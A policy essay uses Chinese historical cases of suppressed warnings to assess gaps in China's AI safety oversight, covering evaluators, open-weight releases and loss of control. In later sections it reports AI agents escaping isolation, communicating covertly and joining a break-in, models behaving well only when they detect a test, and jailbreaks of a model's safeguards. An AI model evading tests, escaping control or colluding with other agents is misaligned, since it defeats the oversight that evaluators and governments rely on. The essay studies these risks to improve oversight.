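In 1988 China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The government set up its first special climate bodies in 1990 and a national coordination committee in 1998, according to an official white paper published by China Daily as *China's policies and actions on climate change* (2008). *Chinese Climate Change Policy, 1988–2013* (2014) shows that the government's view changed slowly. Officials treated climate change as a matter for scientists and diplomats in the late 1980s and as a development issue a decade later. It had become a national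 priority by 2007, when the premier took charge of a new leading group.

State scientists did much of the persuading on climate change. Ding Yihui, who became the first director of China's National Climate Center in 1994, helped lead the IPCC's work on the physical science. His colleagues in China only gradually accepted his argument that human activity now affected the climate more than natural causes did. In June 2005 Ye Duzheng, national weather service head Qin Dahe and other senior scientists wrote to the Party's Central Committee to propose an expert committee on climate change. The government created one in early 2007, according to *Shaping China's Climate Change Epistemic Community*.

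Chan dates the turning point in China's climate policy to the mid-2000s. Until then, leaders had worried that binding limits would slow China's growth, and some commentators called climate policy a Western conspiracy to slow it. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming would affect China, and their 2006 report found that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan wants Chinese policymakers to take up AI safety in the same way, and he thinks officials can take large-scale AI risks seriously without first believing that superintelligence is close.

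International bodies and foreign donors helped throughout. The IPCC gave Chinese scientists evidence and a place in the international debate. The Energy Foundation, a partnership of large American donors, ran a programme that linked Chinese experts with specialists abroad, according to Alliance magazine. Chinese environmental groups mattered less at this stage. *Chinese society confronted with climate change* describes public mobilisation around 2007 as still limited, although nonprofits, students and businesses had started many projects.

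This is the best historical case for relying on insiders, but it has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave its manufacturers products to sell. Chan argues that these benefits can't be the whole explanation, because China has also tried to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. Still, the scientists were recommending a policy with large commercial benefits, and nobody has found a comparable industry that would profit from delaying a powerful AI model.

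The other weakness is that change can take decades. Xi Jinping announced the goal of carbon neutrality in 2020, with support from research at Tsinghua, 30 years after the government set up its first climate bodies. Even so, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace calls the latest plan "a disappointing, conservative document" on climate.

### The 2008 milk scandal

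Melamine is an industrial chemical used in plastics. It contains a lot of nitrogen, which makes milk appear richer in protein than it is, so some Chinese milk sellers watered down their milk and added melamine to pass quality checks. Babies who drank formula made from this milk developed kidney stones, and some suffered kidney failure.

Sanlu, a large dairy company in the northern city of Shijiazhuang, received complaints about sick babies in December 2007. It identified melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local authorities until 2 August, according to official findings reported by Just Food. The national quality regulator may have known before the city did. AsiaNews' *Poisoned powdered milk scandal hushed for months to avoid disturbing Olympics* (2008) says that the regulator had received a complaint about Sanlu's milk by June, and that a television station in Hunan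 covered the sick children in July.

The regulator had exempted Sanlu from inspections because it was a national brand. Shijiazhuang's officials also had reason to stay silent, because large local companies provided jobs and tax revenue. Before the Beijing Olympics opened on 8 August, a propaganda directive quoted by China Digital Times had put "all food safety issues" off limits to reporters. Quartz's *Ten years after China's infant milk tragedy* recounts that journalists who had heard about the babies felt unable to write about them.

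The New Zealand dairy company Fonterra, which owned 43% of Sanlu, learned of the problem at a board meeting on 2 August. *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008) reports that Fonterra urged a recall and the local government blocked it. On 5 September Fonterra told New Zealand's government, which alerted Beijing. On 8 September a newspaper in Gansu province linked sick babies to an unnamed brand of formula. The Shijiazhuang government told the provincial government on 9 September, and the province told Beijing the next day.

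Officials publicly identified Sanlu's formula on 11 September. Jian Guangzhou of a Shanghai newspaper was the first journalist to name the company, and he later resigned and wrote that his ideal was "dead", according to Radio Free Asia's *Milk Scandal Reporter Quits*.

The delay did a lot of harm. Sanlu made 904 tonnes of tainted formula between 2 August and 12 September, according to its managers' indictment, cited by NZ Herald. CFR's *The 2008 Milk Scandal Revisited* reports that the scandal eventually left about 300,000 babies ill and six dead. Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University, asked afterwards whether so many would have fallen ill if the press had reported the first cases. His article shows that a professor at a state university could criticise the silence once the scandal was public, but that was too late to protect the babies who had already drunk the milk.

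Central officials acted quickly once they learned of the scandal. By 16 September inspectors had tested formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22, according to Economic Observer's *Timeline For China's Tainted Milk Scandal* (2008). Two days later the government ended the inspection exemptions. It also dismissed the mayor of Shijiazhuang and the head of the national regulator. Beijing evidently had enough power to act, but the people who knew about the problem had reasons not to report it.

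The secrecy continued after the dismissals. Officials began investigating another dairy, Shanghai Panda, for melamine in early 2009 but waited almost a year to warn the public, according to Chinese press reports cited by Common Dreams (2010). Panda's products had already failed the tests in 2008.

### Beijing's air

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5 (particles small enough to get deep into the lungs), which the city's public reports left out. The embassy refused to stop when China's foreign ministry asked it to in July 2009. The ministry warned of "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences", according to The Japan Times' *Finer details of atmospheric science in Beijing* (2012).

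Andrews found in *Beijing's hazardous blue sky* that over two years the embassy's monitor showed unhealthy pollution on more than 80% of days, while Beijing officials called the air good or excellent nearly 80% of the time. The readings came from a single rooftop, so they could not represent the whole city, let alone the country. Dialogue Earth accepts that they gave a distorted view of China's air, but credits them, together with a spell of severe smog, with provoking a public outcry at the end of 2011.

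Beijing started publishing its own PM2.5 data in January 2012, and 35 stations were doing so by October. Watt (2012) reported that public pressure and the embassy's readings had pushed the city to publish. Public pressure continued after the city began publishing more data. When pollution reached hazardous levels on 12 January 2013, people posted nearly 40 million messages about it on Chinese social media, according to NASA's *Crazy bad air*. The trade publication Pollution Solutions reports that the government had about 500 PM2.5 stations nationwide that year and pledged billions of pounds for a clean-up.

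Official data came a little under four years after the embassy's first posts, and a large clean-up programme came about five years after them. Beijing's air has since improved, although ozone pollution has risen, according to the South China Morning Post's *US embassy in Beijing turns attention to ozone levels*.

The readings probably contributed to Beijing's improvement. Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze studied cities around the world where American embassies published readings and found that pollution fell measurably, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Their result covers many cities, so it doesn't show how much of Beijing's improvement came from one monitor.

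The American embassy mattered because it published an air pollution reading every hour that Chinese officials could not edit or stop. It did not campaign for cleaner air, and American officials said the readings were mainly for American citizens. The Chinese state did almost everything else, including building the national monitoring network, paying for the clean-up and disciplining local governments that hid their emissions.

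### SARS and COVID-19

The first known cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. Yanzhong Huang describes the response in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts sent the province a report marked "top secret" on 27 January, and for three days no official with permission to open it was available. The law treated an infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked prosecution.

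Guangdong admitted to 305 cases on 11 February, but propaganda officials stopped the reporting again on 23 February, shortly before the national legislature's annual session. Beijing's city government hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party's leaders as well as the public. On 2 April Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting that declared the disease under "effective control", because the health ministry had told it so.

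Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, heard the health minister make a similar claim and emailed two television stations to say it was false. Neither followed up, but *Time* magazine published his account on 9 April. He said he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, according to the Hoover Institution. On 17 April the Party's top leaders forbade further concealment, and three days later they removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. By mid-August China had no known cases.

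Jiang's disclosure came on top of a World Health Organization travel warning and weeks of foreign press coverage, so he did not change the policy alone. Although he was an insider, a Party-state doctor with decades of service, he needed a foreign magazine to be heard. He became a national hero, but the authorities later detained him after he wrote to Party leaders condemning the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, according to Ma's *Chinese military surgeon who blew the whistle on Sars cover-up dies*.

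The government responded to SARS by building an online system that let hospitals report diseases directly to the national disease control centre. In January 2018 Xi warned officials to guard against another disease like SARS. In spring 2019 the centre's director, George Gao, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, and that July the health ministry rehearsed its response to an imported coronavirus.

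Gao learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from social media on 30 December 2019. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Yang (2026) uses this to show how local officials bypassed the expensive new system. The officials already had clinical evidence and genetic sequences of the virus. They closed the market where they thought the outbreak had begun, but underestimated the chance that people were infecting one another. Ai Fen and Li Wenliang, two Wuhan doctors who shared warnings with colleagues, were reprimanded.

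Part of the correction came from outside Wuhan. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised fairly early the risk that the disease could spread between people. Visiting specialists from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions in Wuhan in mid-January, and Thailand and Japan found infected travellers. China made the disease a notifiable infection on 20 January, three weeks after Gao saw the news online, and locked down Wuhan a few days later.

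Some of the delay was honest error. Yang says decision-makers had cognitive biases as well as political motives, and Huang points out that Canada also struggled to control SARS. But doctors' warnings are most useful when the evidence is uncertain, and both times officials punished or threatened people for giving them.

China has since revised its infectious disease law. The new version, in force since September 2025, lets officials take their strictest measures against a dangerous disease before they know its cause. Both this law and a separate emergency law prohibit interference with reporting and give some protection to people who report in good faith. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. Yang expects China to handle the next epidemic better, but still sees the first uncertain days as the hardest test, because local officials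 may suffer for passing on bad news.

### What watchdogs elsewhere missed

Outside scrutiny is less dependable than China's critics can make it sound. In 2007 Chinese ingredients tainted with melamine led to one of the largest pet food recalls in American history. The United States had a free press, consumer groups and independent scientists, and any of them could have asked whether sellers were also adding melamine to milk. But Zhao and Lim describe foreign authorities starting their own tests of Chinese dairy products in September 2008, after the milk scandal broke. The United States then recalled sweets, biscuits and milk drinks, according to IRGC (2018). Nobody there is known to have fallen ill, though this was not thanks to the press, consumer groups or scientists.

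Fonterra was also free to speak. It could have gone to a New Zealand newspaper on 3 August, but it didn't tell even its own government until a month later.

Independent experts also misjudged the reporting system that China built after SARS. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Was SARS fallout a lesson for China in global citizenship?*, academics in Beijing and Hong Kong praised the system's reach and speed. They were right about the technology but did not foresee that officials would bypass it. Huang had warned in 2004 that concealment would probably recur without political change. In 2018 inspectors from China's legislature reported weak coordination and poorly supported local disease control. So some insiders saw part of the problem, which many independent observers missed, but they could not get it fixed in time.

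### What separates the cases

| Case | How fast the danger grew | Whom bad news embarrassed | What outsiders could measure | What leaders already accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Over decades | Nobody in particular | Global temperatures and emissions | The science, but not binding limits |
| Tainted milk | Over months | Sanlu, its city and the regulator | Any tin of formula, once they suspected melamine | That food regulation needed reform |
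| Air pollution | Over years | Beijing's officials | The air, from one roof | That smog existed, but not how bad it was |
| SARS | Over weeks | Provincial, city and health officials | Leaked case counts and infections abroad | Little before April 2003 |
| COVID-19 | Over days | Wuhan and Hubei officials | Infections abroad and published virus sequences | That a disease like SARS could return |
| Frontier AI | Gradually, then perhaps suddenly | Developers and the officials who back them | Released models, but not internal ones | Loss of control, but not a slowdown |

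Leaders' acceptance of a danger does not always protect the people who report it. By 2019 Xi had warned about a new SARS and officials had rehearsed for one, yet doctors in Wuhan still got into trouble for reporting the outbreak. A government can more easily accept that epidemics happen than that one is happening now, in a particular city, under a particular official. The same may be true of AI. Xi's speeches and the warning in *Qiushi* make it safe to discuss loss of control in general, but an engineer can't tell from them what will happen to someone who reports that a model at a famous Chinese company has escaped.

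Whether a warning would embarrass someone explains the record better. Climate scientists could repeat their warnings for years without exposing anyone's mistake. In food safety, air pollution and epidemics, the information had to pass through people it would hurt, and they held it back. Outside measurement affected how long they could withhold it, and how fast the danger developed determined how much harm the delay did.

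Five episodes can't prove this, especially since people study failures more than successes. If a Chinese inspector stopped another company from selling tainted milk, there may be no public record of it. China also dealt with several outbreaks between SARS and COVID-19, including bird flu, without a comparable disaster.

### How well the cases fit AI

Frontier AI looks most like climate change in how it reached the political agenda, since leaders changed how they talked about both issues after senior scientists raised the alarm. But AI models improve within months, so a process that takes two decades would be far too slow.

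The milk case is closer to AI model testing. Sanlu's suppliers learned to satisfy a test that didn't measure what buyers cared about, and AI models can do well on a safety test because they recognise it. Officials also had reasons to protect Sanlu, as they do to protect a successful AI developer. The cases are less alike once a problem becomes public, because shops can take formula off their shelves but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Beijing could also sacrifice Sanlu more easily than it could a leading AI company.

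Foreign tests of Chinese open-weight models work somewhat like the embassy's air monitor, because no Chinese official can stop them. But people in Beijing could see the smog, and officials breathed it too. Few users can tell whether a chatbot would resist being shut down, so they have less reason to believe an alarming test result or demand action.

An AI accident inside a company would be most like the first days of the outbreak in Wuhan. A few people would know, the evidence would be confusing, and a quick warning would matter a great deal. The accident might also be easier to hide than an epidemic, because many doctors see an epidemic's patients, while only a handful of engineers might know that a model had copied itself to an outside server. Foreigners might find out only when the model turned up on their own computers, much as Thailand found its first infected traveller.

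Judging by these cases, insiders don't need outside critics when they have years to persuade people and can reach the leadership without going through anyone the warning would embarrass. State scientists may meet both conditions when they write about AI risk in general, but are unlikely to when a particular Chinese model turns out to be dangerous shortly before or after its release.

The outsiders who helped included newspapers in other provinces, a foreign shareholder and its government, an embassy, an American magazine and doctors in Hong Kong. None were Chinese nonprofits, which Huang notes were absent from the fight against SARS. A registered food safety group in Shijiazhuang would have needed official goodwill to survive and might have kept as quiet as the local press. The officials with something to hide did not control any of the outsiders who helped. Some Chinese state bodies can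 also be independent of such officials, such as an inspection team from Beijing or an institute that answers to a different ministry from the one promoting the company.

Another partial remedy could be to give AI engineers the protection and rewards that China's new epidemic laws offer people who report outbreaks. A warning could then reach Beijing without passing through the developer's managers or the city that supports the company. As with epidemics, this would work only if officials still provided the protection and rewards when the news was bad.

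## Whether the unfilled functions raise the risk of catastrophe

An unfilled function raises the risk of catastrophe only if filling it would change what a developer or a government does. An engineer's report, a professor's warning, a failed test or an open letter makes nobody safer unless someone then stops or fixes the dangerous model.

### From a danger to a decision

To prevent a catastrophe, someone has to detect that a model is dangerous, for example that it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The finding then has to reach a person with the power to hold the model back, and that person has to act in time.

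Setting the agenda matters at both the start and the end of this chain. Evaluators rarely test for a danger that nobody has described to them, and an official who has never heard of loss of control may not know what to do with a report of it. People detect the danger through evaluation, and training supplies the evaluators. Public critics share findings with people the developer would rather not tell, which makes the findings harder to ignore. Track II talks let people share findings across borders, which helps when a Chinese model endangers people elsewhere or an American company has already met the same problem.

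If any step in safety work fails, the work done in earlier steps is wasted. Chinese universities and state institutes do the early steps well but are less good at publishing damaging results, and the groups that test for catastrophic risks can't delay a release.

### When a second evaluator helps

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose two institutes test every new model, and each misses a serious danger 30% of the time. How often both miss it depends on whether they tend to miss the same dangers. If p is the miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two institutes' misses, both miss the danger in this share of cases:

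p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term, p², is how often both would miss it if their misses were unrelated. The second term adds the cases where both miss it for the same reason.

| Correlation (ρ) | Dangers both institutes miss | Extra dangers the second institute catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 30% | None |

Two evaluators with the same funder and superior may well miss the same problems. Their ministry may give them the same list of risks, so neither looks for anything else. They may share test questions and get the same limited access from developers. Their staff also learn from the same people which conclusions are unwelcome. CAICT and the centre that is building China's new safety benchmark both belong to the industry ministry, so a second institute there may add less than one would expect from its budget.

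Western evaluators can also make the same mistakes as one another, since they may share donors and methods. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead evaluators in Beijing, Berkeley and London.

An outside group doesn't have to be as good as a state laboratory to be useful. In the same example, if a small group missed half of all dangers but its misses were unrelated to the first institute's, both would miss the same danger 15% of the time. Adding a second state institute with a 30% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 would leave more dangers undetected.

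Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. Suppose one institute finds 70% of dangers and officials act in time on half of those it finds, which prevents 35% of all dangers. Adding an equally good institute whose misses are unrelated to the first's would raise this to 45.5%. Getting officials to act in time on 80% of the first institute's findings instead would raise it to 56%. The second institute would add nothing if it weren't allowed to publish its findings and nobody were allowed to act on them.

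### Reasons to worry less, and more

People who think the gaps in China's AI safety work matter little can point out that the state can order a developer to stop, and that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months. They can also point out that foreigners can test Chinese open-weight models themselves, and that Western nonprofits have not prevented serious incidents in their own countries.

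People who worry more can reply that nobody can recall model weights once they are released, and that the gap in capability may close. Outsiders can't see how developers use their models internally. The state that would order the halt may itself need oversight.

### Beijing's power to stop a release

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights. Because officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that they did not consider any of the three an unacceptable risk.

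He expects them to step in only when dangers they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen, or a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, might change their minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because officials are confident in their control of the Chinese internet.

Officials have at least discussed using this power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Draft export controls followed in October, though Concordia AI said these were "not the end of open weight". The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance",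 which would treat open-weight models differently according to their risk.

A trade ministry may want to keep valuable technology from competitors rather than weapons knowledge from terrorists. A rule that kept the most dangerous weights private would protect people whatever the motive, but officials who chose which weights to restrict by their commercial value could easily choose the wrong ones.

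The power to order a halt therefore reduces catastrophic risk only if someone tells officials when to use it, and the compulsory tests don't provide that warning for weapons or loss of control. Officials will also weigh the danger to China first. Webster thinks they might decide other safeguards are good enough for China, but people in other countries would face the same model with less surveillance and perhaps weaker defences.

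### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, an American group that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be narrowing for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will also match the large jumps that American developers made in April 2026.

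America's National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry used Epoch AI's index to estimate a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Other evidence points to a wider gap. The Decoder reported that CAISI, the US government's evaluator, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an American model released eight months earlier and thought the gap was growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China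 Daily, puts the performance difference at about 3%, the smallest on record, but a small difference in scores can still take many months to close.

There is no clear sign that China is about to close its gap with the United States in AI. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require a fix.

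This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the foreign institutions that China supposedly doesn't need. An American company has to notice and disclose the problem, and someone has to explain it well enough for Chinese officials to recognise it in a Chinese model. Foreign nonprofits do part of that work. When a company withholds the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, Chinese officials don't get the warning either.

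A model can also be less capable than its rivals but more dangerous, because a terrorist may get more help from a model that is six months behind and does what he asks than from a leading model that refuses. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

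### Foreign tests and the release of weights

A company that finds a problem in a closed model can block users, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. AISI therefore describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

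Foreign evaluators often finish their work after a model's weights have been released. Z.AI released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July.

Moonshot gave evaluators a little more time with Kimi K3. It launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Its results, which the two institutes updated in August, show that Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. It still completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. Moonshot released the weights anyway. That may have been defensible for a model well behind the leaders, but it shows that foreign evaluators can warn a Chinese developer without being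 able to stop a release.

Z.AI itself detected the danger in its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety checks with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and then published the weights.

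Outsiders still found serious weaknesses. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos, which is available only to selected users. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in warning about open weights, but Irregular, a security research firm, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

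The developer knew about the danger and foreign evaluators confirmed it, so another Chinese evaluator could have added little by repeating their tests in October. It would have been much more useful for someone to have the power to extend the two-week delay until the safeguards worked, although any safeguard might fail once people can alter the weights.

### What Western nonprofits have prevented

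OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because American models with tighter restrictions had been less useful for the forensic work. The newspaper doesn't report which company noticed the intrusion first.

The nonprofits Redwood Research and METR both investigated afterwards. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigations helped other developers and governments understand what had gone wrong, but they came too late to prevent the break-in. Nonprofits had no authority over OpenAI's internal tests, even though several work across the bay from its headquarters.

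The incident is good evidence that a strong nonprofit sector doesn't stop accidents inside AI companies. It is weaker evidence that the sector prevents nothing, because a company that drops a risky plan after an outside warning has no reason to announce it. The incident also shows that open weights can help defenders, in this case an American company that used a Chinese model.

Chinese companies have reported no comparable escape. AsiaOne says that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. Perhaps none has, since Chinese models are less capable. But people learned of the American escape because the developer disclosed it, and if a Chinese developer kept quiet, there would be fewer employees, journalists and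 independent investigators who might expose it. The lack of known escapes is therefore only modest reassurance about what happens inside Chinese companies.

### Biological and cyber misuse

The most important safeguard China lacks against misuse by criminals and terrorists is evaluation of models before release, backed by the power to delay release. The need is greater for biology than for hacking. AISI treats the months between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one as time for defenders to find and fix software weaknesses using the closed model. Nobody can fix a population's vulnerability to an unknown pathogen in the same way. Yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

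China could fill much of this gap without any new nonprofit. Besides adding weapons to the registration tests, regulators could require staged releases, with a minimum wait before a developer publishes a powerful model's weights. A two-week wait would have been too short for CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2, but a month would have been enough.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June executive order under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to their models before release. The order is voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing, so American law isn't an example for China to follow here. Beijing could go further than Washington simply by making a similar period compulsory.

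Another partial remedy is mutual recognition, in which governments accept the results of each other's tests. CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva in July that invites organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity. This could save much duplicate work, but it could also make evaluators more likely to miss the same problems. If a pass in London let a developer skip the test in Beijing, only one government would check a model that two might have checked. Governments would gain more by recognising each other's failing results, so that a model that failed a biological test in one country couldn't go on general release in the other until someone had resolved the problem.

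Passing a safety test shouldn't count for too much, though. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers respond by combining several layers of protection, which helps most when the layers don't all fail for the same reason.

### Loss of control

An AI system may escape before its developer releases it, so the most important gap is that no one outside the company can see what happens during training and internal use. Even officials who believe they could shut down a rogue system need to learn about it while they can still find every copy.

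A nonprofit would not solve this problem unless developers gave it access. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed this. China's standards do let developers commission outside safety assessments. The government could make these assessments compulsory for the most capable internal models and require companies to report escapes within hours. The reports should go to an agency that isn't responsible for the industry's growth. Legal protection for engineers who report directly would help when managers want to delay reporting.

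Evaluators also need a protected right to publish. A rule could let a university or state institute publish its verdict on a named model after, say, 30 days, without the consent of the developer or the ministry. The developer would have time to respond, and the evaluator could leave out details that might help an attacker. CAICT would then have less reason to hide names, and an official who ignored a bad result would have to explain why. The Party could override this right when it mattered most, but the right would still help in ordinary cases, where an institute stays silent out of habit or to keep companies volunteering.

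Western experts also want evaluators outside the state. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July dialogue on AI governance generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed in addition to government safety institutes.

### Misuse of AI by a state

A government can also use AI to do harm on a very large scale, for example by tracking down its opponents or fighting a war with autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could find people from fragments of information and engineer drones to hit moving targets. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do work that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. Because such experts can refuse, leak or resign, replacing them with software would remove one of the few checks on a government that wants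 to abuse its power.

These tests weren't about China, and any capable state could use such models. Anthropic can filter its own service, but those filters don't affect a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

Beijing's power to halt a developer doesn't help when the danger is Beijing's own use of AI. Public criticism that the government can't silence matters most for this danger. Chinese universities and state institutes are less able to provide such criticism than to perform any other function, and a domestic nonprofit would hardly do better.

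Western checks on state misuse of AI are stronger than China's but not secure. A US national security memorandum of June 2026, which Tanner and colleagues also describe, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. American nonprofits and journalists can still criticize that policy publicly and sometimes challenge it in court.

The partial remedies for this danger come mostly from outside China. Foreign researchers can measure how well Chinese open-weight models perform surveillance and targeting tasks, and foreign newspapers can report what they learn about how the state uses them. Governments can agree on limits, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions, though compliance is hard to verify. Inside China, requiring several agencies to approve the most dangerous uses might prevent some abuses by a single ministry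 or province, but it wouldn't restrain the Party's top leaders.
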